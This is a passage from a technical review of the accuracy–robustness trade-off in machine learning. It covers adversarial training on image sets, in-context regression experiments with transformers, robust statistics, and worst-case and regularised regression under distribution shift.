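Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the trade-off they found may be inevitable in practice. People seem to be a counterexample, since tiny pixel changes don't affect what we recognise. They reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use brittle features that people ignore.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that image classification differs from the theorem's setting. They measure the distance between two images as the largest difference in any single pixel value. If images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest class makes no mistakes, even when an adversary changes the image by less than r. The changed image is still within r of its own class and more than r from any other, so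 its label stays the same.

They then measured the distances in four standard image sets, with pixel values running from 0 to 1:

| Image set | Usual limit on the adversary's change | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
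| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The distances exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images in the last two sets. In every set, the classes are separated by at least three times the distance the adversary can move an image, and the proof requires only slightly more than twice that distance. By contrast, in the theorem's setting the classes overlap, and the adversary can move each weak input by the full distance between the class averages.

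This is a good reply to the claim that the theorem describes these image sets. It is weaker evidence that anyone can train a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues measured samples, and they acknowledge that the underlying distributions could contain closer pairs. The distance requirement is also easy to meet, because two different CIFAR-10 photographs will nearly always differ by 0.2 in at least one of their 3,072 numbers. Finally, the proof assumes that we know where each class lies, which is what a learner has to find out. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this last point in general terms. Accurate classifiers are learnable and robust ones exist, but that doesn't mean a learner can find one that is both.

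Yang and colleagues' own experiments fit this. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reached 99.84% accuracy on the training images but only 83.51% on new ones, where ordinary training reached 93.81%. That looks more like overfitting than a conflict built into the data. To reduce overfitting, they tried dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On the house numbers, dropout raised one robust method's accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10%, and its accuracy under attack from 54.37% to 62.41%. It also raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 95.85% to 96.66%, so the gap in ordinary accuracy narrowed from 4.0 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, the same method improved by less than a point and stayed more than seven points behind ordinary training.

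Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how limited data can create a trade-off even when the true relation is perfectly robust. Their argument uses a linear model with three inputs. Suppose the true relation is y = x₁ + 5x₃ (the numbers are invented), so x₂ is irrelevant, and the learner has seen a single example, (0, 0, 1), with answer 5. Of all the coefficients that fit, the learner picks 0, 0 and 5 because they have the smallest sum of squares. The first coefficient should be 1, and the other two are correct.

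Suppose the learner then sees a second example, (1, 1, 0), with its correct answer, 1. The smallest coefficients that fit both examples are ½, ½ and 5. The first coefficient has improved, but the learner now gives weight to an irrelevant input. If x₁ has variance 1, x₂ has variance 9 and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean zero, the risk rises from 1 to ¼ + 9/4, or 2.5. The new example has made the predictions worse, even though it contains no noise. A third example, such as (1, 0, 0), would determine all the coefficients and bring the risk to zero.

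Adversarial training adds examples of this kind, altered inputs with their correct answers, so it can raise ordinary error when data are scarce. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) illustrates this effect with a true function shaped like a staircase. Given a few points, ordinary training fits a straight line, which is nearly right everywhere. Robust training has to fit the flat steps around those points, and its predictions are badly wrong farther away until it has data from enough of the staircase.

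If this is the cause, more data should help, and the extra data need no labels. In robust self-training, an ordinary model first labels a large collection of unlabelled inputs, and a second model then trains adversarially on everything. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model has no more ordinary error than the first and does equally well under attack. On CIFAR-10 they added 500,000 unlabelled images:

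| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The accuracy lost to robust training falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 when both methods have the unlabelled images. Limited data therefore seem to explain a good part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, but more than half of it remains. Training for robustness to rotations and shifts involved no trade-off even without the unlabelled images, and slightly raised accuracy on unaltered images, from 94.6% to 95.0%.

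Two findings on sample size seem to conflict but can both be true. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the training set grows, while Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved accuracy when the training set was small, particularly on MNIST, and reduced it when the training set was large. With very few examples, adversarial training acts as ordinary regularisation and reduces sampling error, as biased estimators do even without distribution shift. Raghunathan and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which, against a weak adversary, the gap first grows with the sample and then shrinks to nothing.

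Some trade-offs remain even with unlimited data. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) analyses linear regression, and classification with two bell-shaped classes, in the limit of infinitely many examples. For each level of ordinary risk, it calculates the lowest achievable risk under attack. Generally, no single model minimises both risks, and the size of the conflict depends on the adversary's strength, the number of inputs and the correlations between them. But the conflict can vanish when the adversary's changes are limited by Euclidean distance, and one model then minimises both.

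So the two sides mostly prove results about different kinds of data. A predictor can be both accurate and robust when the classes are well separated and no permitted change alters the correct answer, though finding one may take more data or better methods. When the inputs leave the answer uncertain, as they do for loan applicants and in the hospital example, an unstable clue can contain information that the stable ones lack, and ignoring it then lowers accuracy however much data the learner has.

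### Fragile features in medical images

*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fragile patterns help and harm real classifiers. It used the same type of network on five sets of small medical images from different kinds of scan and slide.

They first checked that the fragile patterns are informative on their own. They took training images that an ordinary network classified correctly, picked a wrong class at random for each, altered the image imperceptibly until the network predicted that class, and relabelled the image with it. To a radiologist, the new training set would look like ordinary scans with random labels. Only the fragile patterns still matched the labels. A new network trained on this set still reached 59.24% accuracy on unaltered tissue images (PathMNIST), against 11% for guessing, and 81.62% accuracy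 at recognising pneumonia, against 50% for guessing.

They then compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely much less on such patterns. The test images were either unaltered or corrupted by blurring, noise, changes in contrast, file compression and the like. Nobody chose these corruptions to fool a particular network. The table gives average accuracy over classes for the two sets where robust training cost the most:

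| Image set | Ordinary network, unaltered | Robust network, unaltered | Ordinary network, corrupted | Robust network, corrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PathMNIST (tissue) | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST (retinal scans) | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five sets, robust training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 2 to 12 points. It raised accuracy on corrupted images by 8 to 33 points in every set except the pneumonia X-rays, where the robust network was not the best.

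The accuracy-robustness explanation predicts this result, and the relabelling experiment adds direct evidence that the ordinary networks had useful but fragile patterns to exploit. The main weakness is the choice of shifts. Blur, noise and compression mostly alter fine detail, which is probably where many of the fragile patterns lie, so these tests may make the robust networks look better than they are. Mouton and colleagues note that they used no images from independent sources, such as other hospitals, and did not train any network on corrupted images, which might have narrowed the gap more easily. Their images were also only 32 pixels wide. Whether less accurate models usually do better on natural shifts is a separate question, and most benchmark evidence suggests they do worse.

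### Can causal knowledge remove the conflict?

In the hospital example, someone who knew that illness determines the dose and that prescribing habits vary would know which input to distrust. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that causal knowledge of this kind can soften or resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness, along with similar conflicts involving fairness, privacy and explanation. Ordinary accuracy rewards the use of every correlation in the training data, so they propose aiming instead for accuracy under interventions, meaning deliberate or natural changes to the process that produces the data. A predictor built on the causes of the answer, unlike one built on shortcuts, should keep working under such changes.

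They illustrate this with simulated data on whether patients return to hospital within 30 days. A laboratory measurement and hospital policy both affect readmission, while an imaging artefact varies between hospitals but has no effect on patients. The data also include age and type of insurance, which the model is not supposed to use. A model given the true causal diagram kept only the laboratory measurement and the hospital's identity. It was the most accurate of five models on the ordinary test data, but a different model did best on a hospital held out of training. That model had less causal knowledge but had trained on data from several simulated hospitals.

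The causal model was the only one that received the hospital's identity directly, while the others had to infer it from the noisy artefact. This extra input may explain much of its higher accuracy, so the result may not show that a predictor can be robust without losing accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues mention this difference. They also stress that the simulation is one linear model with fixed parameter values and a known causal diagram, and that a wrong diagram can lead a learner to rely on the wrong variables.

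In the severity and dose example, we can use causal knowledge to identify which input to drop, but dropping it still increases the risk by the same amount. At the first hospital, the predictor that uses C alone has a risk of 1, twice that of the optimal predictor. It becomes the better choice if we instead judge predictors by their accuracy under interventions, but a hospital whose prescribing habits never change would still be worse off using it.

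The effect of a cause can also change. Suppose prescribing stays the same but a new treatment makes exposure to the toxin harmless, so that Y = N. The predictor that uses C alone now has a risk of 2, and the average of C and S has a risk of 0.75. The rule that uses only the dose does best, with a risk of 0.56, although it did worst when prescribing changed.

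## What happens when the optimal learner can be computed exactly?

We could calculate every risk in the hospital example because we wrote down the distributions. We can't do this for most trained neural networks, because nobody knows the lowest achievable risk on data such as photographs or medical scans. So when one network beats another after a shift, we can't tell how far either was from the optimal predictor. Experiments on in-context learning avoid this problem.

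In-context learning means solving a new problem from examples in the input. Someone might give a language model three English sentences with their Italian translations, then a fourth English sentence, which the model translates into Italian. Its parameters don't change while it does this.

In the regression version, the input is a list of numerical pairs, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, ..., ending with an x whose y the network has to predict. Every y in a list equals w·x plus noise, with the same coefficients w. Researchers call w a task, and each new list can have a different one. After training on many lists, the network is itself a learner, since it uses a handful of examples to make a prediction.

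The experimenters choose the training tasks, so they know the exact prior over w. The optimal learner is therefore the Bayes-optimal learner for those tasks, which is the posterior mean. The experimenters can compute its answers.

### Two slopes

Suppose every training task has one input, x, and a slope, w, that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The learner sees four examples, all at x = 1, with Gaussian noise of variance 0.25. It must predict the noise-free answer at x = 1, which is w.

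Let ȳ be the average of the four answers. Given these answers, a slope of +1 is exp(32ȳ) times as probable as a slope of −1, so the posterior mean is

(exp(32ȳ) − 1) / (exp(32ȳ) + 1)

This is almost exactly 1 when ȳ is 0.5 or more, and almost exactly −1 when ȳ is −0.5 or less. It cannot go above 1 for any set of examples.

Ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 predicts 4ȳ/(4 + 0.25), or about 0.94ȳ. Its expected squared error is about 0.055 + 0.0035w², where the first term is variance and the second is squared bias.

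| True slope | Bayes-optimal learner for slopes ±1 | Ridge regression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (a training task) | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.09 |

On the training tasks, the Bayesian learner's error is hundreds of times smaller than ridge regression's. It remains more accurate as long as the true slope is within about 0.25 of +1 or −1. When the true slope is 3, it confidently estimates 1, and more examples don't help. With a hundred examples, its squared error is still 4, while ridge regression's falls to about 0.003.

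### Thousands of regression problems

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. Their tasks had 8 coefficients, the lists had up to 16 examples, and the noise variance σ² was 0.25. They drew M training tasks from a bell-shaped distribution with variance 1 in every direction and trained a transformer on only those tasks. Each list combined one of the tasks with new inputs and noise, so the transformer could memorise tasks but not lists.

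The optimal learner for M equally likely tasks w₁, …, w_M is a weighted average of them:

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

The weight pᵢ is large if task i fits the examples well. Raventós and colleagues call this learner the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. The two-slope learner is the case M = 2. The test used new tasks drawn from the full bell-shaped distribution, for which the Bayes-optimal learner is ridge regression (with nλ = σ² in the earlier formula).

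With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched dMMSE, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, it began to move from dMMSE toward ridge regression. Its error on new tasks fell well below dMMSE's, while its error on the training tasks rose above the minimum that dMMSE achieves. Both errors were measured on fresh lists, so this is a real trade-off between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy after a shift.

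They then gave the network two and four times as many lists without adding any tasks. With up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), the extra lists brought the network closer to dMMSE, the optimal learner for those tasks. With 2¹⁵ (32,768) or more, they brought it closer to ridge regression instead, although dMMSE would still have had a lower training loss. Raventós and colleagues call the point between these values the task-diversity threshold. The threshold grew only moderately with the size of the problem, to roughly 2¹⁵ tasks with 16 coefficients and 2¹⁶ with 32.

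Imprecise memory of thousands of training tasks doesn't seem to fully explain why the transformer differs from dMMSE. The test used a blurred version of dMMSE, which replaced each remembered task with a Gaussian centred on it, with the width chosen to give the lowest error on new tasks. From 2¹³ tasks upwards, the transformer still had a lower error on new tasks than this blurred estimator.

They also varied the training procedure:

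- Weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters, consistently lowered the threshold. But the networks above the threshold then matched ridge regression less well.
- A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, and was less accurate overall. Making it deeper or wider raised its threshold, while widening the larger network had no effect.
- Training the small network for four times as long left its threshold where it was.

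The last result suggests that the networks above the threshold were not simply undertrained. Below the threshold, the small network's predictions first approached those of ridge regression and then moved away towards dMMSE, so early stopping would have helped on new tasks. The training step at which they came closest to ridge regression grew roughly as M^0.47, so it almost doubled when the number of tasks, M, quadrupled. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, the predictions instead kept approaching those of ridge regression until training ended.

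How strongly this supports the accuracy-robustness explanation depends on what we mean by more data. Above the threshold, the network keeps its advantage over dMMSE even when there are more lists from the same tasks, so ordinary sampling error can't explain it. But the training tasks are a random sample from the same distribution as the test tasks. As M grows, dMMSE converges to ridge regression and the advantage disappears, though with many coefficients this requires an enormous number of tasks. So the network is partly avoiding overfitting to a sample of tasks, much as the James-Stein estimator avoids overfitting to a sample of readings. A cleaner test would use tasks of a kind that never appears in training, however many tasks the network sees.

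### A sphere with a piece missing

Goddard and colleagues ran such a test in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*. Each task had 10 coefficients whose squares added up to 1, so it was a point on a sphere in 10 dimensions. They trained each network on tasks from a cap, meaning all the points within some angle of a fixed pole, and drew a new task for every list. The angle ranged from 15° to 180° (the whole sphere) in steps of 15°. They tested the networks on tasks from narrow bands at increasing distances from the pole, with 50 examples in each list.

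With caps smaller than about 120°, error was low inside the cap and rose outside it. From about 120°, error was low and nearly the same at every distance, even on the far side of the sphere. With added noise of variance 0.25, the change came at about 135°.

The Bayes-optimal learner for a cap assigns zero probability to tasks outside it. With little noise, the best it can generally do for an outside task is settle on the nearest point of the cap. If the cap extends to 120° and the true task lies at 175°, that point is 55° away and the squared error is about 0.85, compared with 1 for always predicting zero. The networks did far better than the Bayes-optimal learner on such tasks.

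Goddard and colleagues explain that the networks failed to fit the Bayesian solution. This must be true, since a network that fitted it everywhere would make the same errors. But it does not show why the networks differed from that solution in a useful way, when many more of the possible differences would have made them perform badly everywhere.

A separate comparison with ordinary least squares, which uses no prior, gives an idea of how much accuracy the general solution loses on tasks inside the cap. Networks trained on small caps, which did badly outside them, did better than least squares inside them when the list was short, because they exploited the cap to narrow down the answer. Networks trained on caps of 120° or more did about as well as least squares, except that without noise least squares makes no error once it has 10 examples, while the networks still made a small one.

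Without noise, that advantage exists only on short lists. Ten noiseless examples determine the task, so with 50 a learner can be perfect both inside and outside the cap. The noiseless test on full lists therefore doesn't show that a network has to give up accuracy inside the cap to do well outside it. The noisy test is better evidence of a trade-off, because the prior still helps a little however long the list is.

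Geometry is another reason to be careful. In 10 dimensions most of a sphere's surface lies near its equator, so a 120° cap covers about 94% of the surface and leaves out only a small region far from the pole. However, the change also came at about 120° in 3 dimensions, where the cap covers only 75%. Networks trained on 45° caps, which cover less than 1% of the surface in 10 dimensions, also generalised to some extent beyond them.

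The number of training tasks mattered too, and a wide spread of tasks did not make up for having too few. When Goddard and colleagues restricted training to between 4 and 2,048 tasks from each cap, networks trained on few tasks did badly even on new tasks inside the cap.

### Why does training stop short of the optimum?

One possible reason is that the network can't represent the optimal learner. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, analyse a stripped-down transformer for which this is the case. Apart from a small extra term, it predicts

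ŷ = xᵀA · (average of yᵢxᵢ over the examples)

and training only chooses the matrix A.

In the two-slope problem, A is a single number a and the prediction is aȳ. Its expected squared error on the training tasks is

(1 − a)² + 0.0625a²

which is lowest at a = 1/1.0625, or about 0.94. This is exactly the multiplier that ridge regression uses. So a network of this kind, trained on nothing but slopes of +1 and −1, would have a squared error of only 0.09 at a slope of 3. It has nowhere to store the two slopes. All it can pick up from them is their average square, which is 1, the same as for the bell-shaped distribution.

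The matrix has to capture how widely the tasks spread in each direction, which takes about d tasks when each task has d coefficients. Lu and colleagues find that, for long lists and plentiful training data, the gap between error on new tasks and error on training tasks closes once the number of tasks exceeds d. dMMSE closes this gap only if the number of tasks grows exponentially with d. Parts of Lu and colleagues' derivation are plausible but not rigorous, and they check these by simulation. They also saw a similar change in small nonlinear transformers, at slightly fewer than d tasks.

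For the 8 coefficients in the Raventós experiment, this theory would put the change at about 8 tasks, but the observed threshold was over 16,000. The two groups measure the change differently, but the main reason for the gap is probably that a large enough ordinary transformer can memorise tasks, and does so when there are few. The theory explains why a restricted learner generalises, but not why a network that can memorise ends up not doing so.

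Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, propose a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. They trained two-layer transformers on the same kind of problem, with 8 coefficients but less noise (a variance of 0.125). Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up close to dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended up close to ridge regression. The threshold evidently depends heavily on the details of the experiment. With 16 to 128 tasks, a network's error on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as the network specialised.

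Their explanation borrows from the theory of Bayesian inference for models such as neural networks. After n examples, the posterior favours whichever solution has the lower value of

n × loss + λ log n

where λ measures the solution's complexity, as a kind of effective number of parameters. Suppose dMMSE has a loss that is 0.01 lower than that of ridge regression but a complexity that is 10 higher (the numbers are invented). The simpler solution wins until n reaches about 9,100, and dMMSE wins after that. With more training tasks, the two estimators give more similar answers, so the difference in loss shrinks. If it shrinks to 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples, even if the complexity stays the same. Beyond some number of tasks, training ends before the switch.

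Carroll and colleagues estimated λ for their trained networks. Among those that ended near dMMSE, λ increased with the number of tasks, as expected, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the number of tasks where networks begin to approach ridge regression temporarily. Unexpectedly, it stopped increasing above 32 tasks. A bigger difficulty is that, under the theory, dMMSE should always be favoured eventually, yet the networks above the threshold never showed any sign of moving away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider several explanations, including limited capacity, too little training, a loss of flexibility late in training, and a difference between gradient-based training and Bayesian inference, but reach no firm conclusion.

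*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into numerical predictions. It models a network's output as a weighted average of a memorising predictor, such as dMMSE, and a generalising one, such as ridge regression. The weights depend on each predictor's loss, its complexity and the amount of training so far. In the two-slope problem, equal weights would give a squared error of about 0.015 at a slope of 1 and 1.2 at a slope of 3, both between the errors of the two pure learners.

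With three free parameters, this model almost perfectly predicted the outputs of real transformers throughout training on linear regression, a classification problem and a problem about drawing balls from urns. It also correctly predicted that the time before a network switches to memorising grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks. The exponent of 0.47 that Raventós and colleagues found applies to an earlier moment, when the network comes closest to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues use "rationally" to mean that the network behaves like an ideal learner with limited resources and a preference for simple solutions.

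They assume that preference, along with a standard curve for how loss falls during training. The good fit therefore shows that a preference for simplicity is enough to produce the observed behaviour, but it doesn't explain where the preference comes from or why the simple solution should work on new tasks. The second question has a fairly clear answer in these experiments. The experimenters drew the training tasks from a smooth, symmetrical distribution, and the rule that suits the whole distribution is simpler than a list of thousands of tasks. With two training tasks, the list is simpler than the rule, and an ordinary transformer learns it.

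Neither account deals directly with the missing piece of the sphere, because both draw their test tasks from the same distribution as their training tasks. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) comes closer. It considers tasks that lie in low-dimensional subspaces, and proves that if these are diverse enough, the model can generalise to regions where the training distribution has zero probability. In this analysis, the model first learns the structure that the tasks share and then, much faster, what distinguishes them. The paper reports consistent results from experiments with GPT-2-type transformers.

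Goddard and colleagues leave open which prior would produce their networks' behaviour. Whether a network with such a prior should count as optimal after all is a separate dispute. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) addresses the related question of what a trained network in effect believes about the task. Its network outputs a full probability distribution instead of a single number, so researchers can sample continuations of a list and examine them.

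### From regression to language models

Large language models also solve new tasks from examples in their input, but these experiments don't establish that they can do so because they fall short of the optimum for their training data. Nobody can calculate the optimal predictor for a large collection of text, so nobody can check whether a language model falls short of it in the way these small networks do. Raventós and colleagues also point out that we don't know how to sort the contents of a text collection into tasks, let alone how to measure their diversity. They say only that their result "may imply" that language models can solve many tasks quite unlike most of their training text.

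Lu and colleagues also assume that the network trains on a fixed dataset until it fits the data exactly, whereas developers train language models mostly on text that is new to the model. For this reason, Lu and colleagues expect some of their findings not to carry over to language models, including a double-descent curve in the number of training lists.

All the new tasks in these experiments are also close relatives of the old ones. A network that has learned to solve linear regression in general can handle any linear task, and the tests require little more than that. Goddard and colleagues cite three studies in which transformers largely failed under other shifts, even in this setting. The failures came after a change in the distribution of the inputs, after a change in the relation between inputs and answers, and on tasks at right angles to every training task. They suspect that in the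 first case the training inputs were not varied enough. When they restricted the training inputs, rather than the tasks, to a cap of the sphere, they again found a change from specialised to general behaviour, at about 105°, but it was much less clear-cut.

Raventós and colleagues found that, below the task-diversity threshold, training on more data without adding tasks moved the network towards dMMSE and away from the solution that works on new tasks. If language has a similar threshold, training a model on more text of the same kinds could make it worse at new tasks.

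## How much accuracy is worth giving up for robustness?

The oldest precise answers come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that still work when the data only roughly follow the assumed distribution. Its standard example is the choice between a mean and a median. An estimate is "optimal" here if it has the lowest variance when the assumed distribution is right.

### The mean and the median

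Suppose a laboratory measures the same quantity n times. If the errors are normal (bell-shaped) with variance 1, the mean of the readings has a variance of 1/n, and no other unbiased estimate does better. The median is also right on average, but in large samples its variance is

1/(4nf²)

where f is the density of the readings at the centre. For normal errors f is 1/√(2π), so the variance is π/2 divided by n, or about 1.57/n. The laboratory would need 57% more readings to get the same precision from the median.

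John Tukey (1960), in *A Survey of Sampling from Contaminated Distributions*, asked what happens when a few of the readings are less precise than the rest. Suppose a fraction ε of them have errors with k times the usual standard deviation. Multiplied by n, the variances become

mean: 1 + ε(k² − 1)

median: 1.57/(1 − ε + ε/k)²

The variance of the mean grows with k², whereas the imprecise readings affect the variance of the median only by slightly lowering the density at the centre. With k = 3, the two variances are equal when about 10% of the readings are imprecise. With k = 10, they are equal at about 0.6%.

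The laboratory might not notice the problem. If 1% of readings have three times the usual spread, a sample of 100 contains one of them on average, and about two thirds of such readings fall within three ordinary standard deviations of the truth.

Peter Huber (1964), in *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, proposed a compromise. His estimator minimises a loss that grows with the square of the error up to a cutoff c and in a straight line after that. In effect, it moves any reading more than c away from the estimate in to a distance of c, then takes the mean, repeating until the estimate stops changing. A single wild reading can therefore shift the result only slightly. The table gives large-sample variances, multiplied by n, with c = 1.5:

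| Imprecise readings | Mean | Median | Huber's estimator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.57 | 1.04 |
| 1%, three times the spread | 1.08 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 10%, three times the spread | 1.80 | 1.80 | 1.30 |
| 1%, ten times the spread | 1.99 | 1.60 | 1.07 |
| 10%, ten times the spread | 10.9 | 1.90 | 1.45 |

Huber's estimator has 4% more variance than the mean when the data are perfectly normal. But with 10% contamination, its variance cannot exceed 1.52, however extreme the errors, as long as they are symmetric, while the mean's variance has no limit. This is a worthwhile trade-off, but it requires guessing the share of bad readings. Huber showed that the cutoff with the lowest worst-case variance depends on that share, and is about 1.95 for 1% and 1.14 for 10%.

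The laboratory makes a wrong assumption about the data it has, and nothing changes between training and use. The remedy, robust statistics, mostly works by changing the loss function, as Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) explain in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*. In regression, a loss that grows more slowly than the square of the error protects against errors in the answers, but not necessarily in the inputs.

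### Preparing for the worst nearby distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation keeps the loss function and instead changes the distribution on which the learner has to do well. It chooses the predictor f that minimises

max R_Q(f), over all Q in U

where U is a set of distributions near the training distribution. If U contains only the training distribution, this gives the ordinary optimal learner. The larger U is, the more cautious the result.

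Duchi and Namkoong limit U using a statistical distance that lets Q change how common each kind of case is, but not introduce cases that never occur in training. The worst Q makes the cases with the largest losses more common, so the method in effect concentrates on hard cases. One version minimises the average loss over, say, the worst-off 5% of the population.

They tested this on simulated yes-or-no questions with five inputs and 100 training examples, and gradually rotated the true boundary between the answers. Ordinary training had the lowest average loss without rotation. Under large rotations the ranking reversed, and the most cautious version did best. Part of this gain may come from caution alone, because their loss penalises confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones.

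Caution also makes learning slower. For that most cautious version, the best possible worst-case guarantee on estimation error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/3) instead of the usual n^(−1/2). Halving the guaranteed error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

A larger U doesn't always change the predictor, though. Duchi and Namkoong point out that when the inputs and the answer are jointly bell-shaped with mean zero, ordinary least squares has the smallest errors at every percentile, so it also has the lowest worst-case risk for every size of U. In the hospital example, where the dose was a spurious feature, minimising worst-case risk would therefore give the dose the same weight as before. So allowing for every reweighting of the data would not protect against a particular change in how doctors prescribe.

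### How protection becomes a penalty

For other choices of U, worst-case training is the same as regularisation. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, prove this for linear regression when an adversary can alter the inputs. Let X be the table of inputs, with one column per input, and y the list of answers. The adversary may add to each column i any list of numbers δᵢ whose length (the square root of its sum of squares) is at most cᵢ. For any coefficients β, the largest error the adversary can cause is

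|y − Xβ| + Σ cᵢ|βᵢ|

The proof takes three steps:

1. Let z = y − Xβ be the list of errors before the change. Afterwards it is z − Σ βᵢδᵢ.
2. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so the new length is at most |z| + Σ cᵢ|βᵢ|.
3. The adversary can reach this limit by moving every column parallel to z, with the sign that makes the errors larger.

Minimising the worst-case error is therefore the same as minimising the ordinary error plus a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. When all the cᵢ are equal, this is the lasso, a method that tends to set many coefficients to zero. The lasso usually squares the error, but this only changes the size of penalty needed. If the adversary instead has one budget for the total squared change to the table, the penalty becomes the length of β, and the method is close to ridge regression.

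Ridge regression itself corresponds to random noise. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, give a short derivation. Suppose that after training, each input k picks up new measurement error ξₖ, which averages zero, has variance vₖ and is independent of everything else. When we expand the squared error, the cross terms average zero, which leaves

E[(Y − (X + ξ)·b)²] = E[(Y − X·b)²] + Σ vₖbₖ²

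If each variance can be anything up to λ, the worst case is λ for every input, and the worst-case risk is exactly the ridge objective with penalty λ.

Suppose Y equals a single input X with variance 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression gives X a coefficient of b = 1/(1 + λ). If the input then gains noise of variance v, the risk is (1 − b)² + vb².

| Penalty | No new noise | v = 0.2 | v = 0.5 | v = 1 |
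| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ = 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| λ = 2 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

A ridge penalty of 0.5 is ideal for noise of variance 0.5, and it does better than no penalty once the variance exceeds 0.2. A penalty of 2 does better than no penalty only when the variance exceeds 0.5. In general, a penalty of λ helps when the variance exceeds λ/(2 + λ), so a small penalty can be about twice the ideal size before it does more harm than good. These figures assume unlimited data, so this benefit of ridge regression, unlike the reduction in sampling error, does not shrink as the sample grows.

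The penalty in this derivation protects against independent noise in the inputs, and the lasso protects against bounded changes to them. Neither is guaranteed to protect against a change in the relation between input and answer, such as doctors reversing how they prescribe. In Xu and colleagues' theorem, an analyst who already knows which input to distrust can give it a larger bound cᵢ, which penalises it more heavily.

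Bertsimas and Copenhaver show that worst-case training is equivalent to adding a penalty when we limit a disturbance by how much error it can cause relative to the size of the coefficients, but that the two differ in general.

### The best penalty when the relation changes

Concept shift needs a separate analysis. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated with variance 1, the true coefficients are β in training and β̃ afterwards, and β has length 1. With unlimited data, ridge regression predicts with cβ, where c = 1/(1 + λ). Let κ be the length of β̃ and θ the angle between the two sets of coefficients. The risk after the shift, leaving out noise in the answers, is

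|β̃ − cβ|² = κ² − 2cκ cos θ + c²

This is a parabola in c, with its lowest point at c = κ cos θ. If the coefficients keep their direction but shrink to 80% of their size, the best multiplier is 0.8, which corresponds to a penalty of 0.25. If they keep their size but turn by 60°, the best multiplier is 0.5, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.

In *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn solve the limited-data case exactly, in the limit of many inputs and many examples. They set the penalty to the value that is best without any shift, because an analyst would get roughly that value by cross-validation, which tests different penalties on held-out training data. This learner predicts zero when it has no data, so c = 0, and it reaches c = 1 with unlimited data. For inputs of equal variance, the risk moves steadily from its value at c = 0 to its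 value at c = 1 as the data grow. More data therefore helps if the bottom of the parabola, at c = κ cos θ, is closer to 1 than to 0. If κ cos θ is below ½, every additional example makes the predictions worse on average.

Nguyen and colleagues call this sharp boundary a phase transition, and its position doesn't depend on how noisy the data are. More data hurts if the coefficients shrink to less than half their size, or if they keep their size but turn by more than 60°. It also hurts if some inputs become useless and the ones that keep their effects account for less than half of the original signal.

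When some inputs vary more than others, a learner picks up the ones that vary a lot first, because they take less data to learn. This order also affects how risk changes as the data grow. If strong concept shift affects only the inputs that vary little, risk falls at first, then rises once the learner starts to rely on those inputs. If the shift affects only the inputs that vary a lot, risk rises at first and then falls.

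They also trained transformers on regression lists with 32 inputs and again found that, after a strong shift, a longer list of examples made the predictions worse. Sampling error can't explain harm that grows with the amount of data, so this is good evidence for the accuracy-robustness explanation. However, the shift has to be large, because below 60° a learner that keeps its old coefficients still does better than one that has learned nothing.

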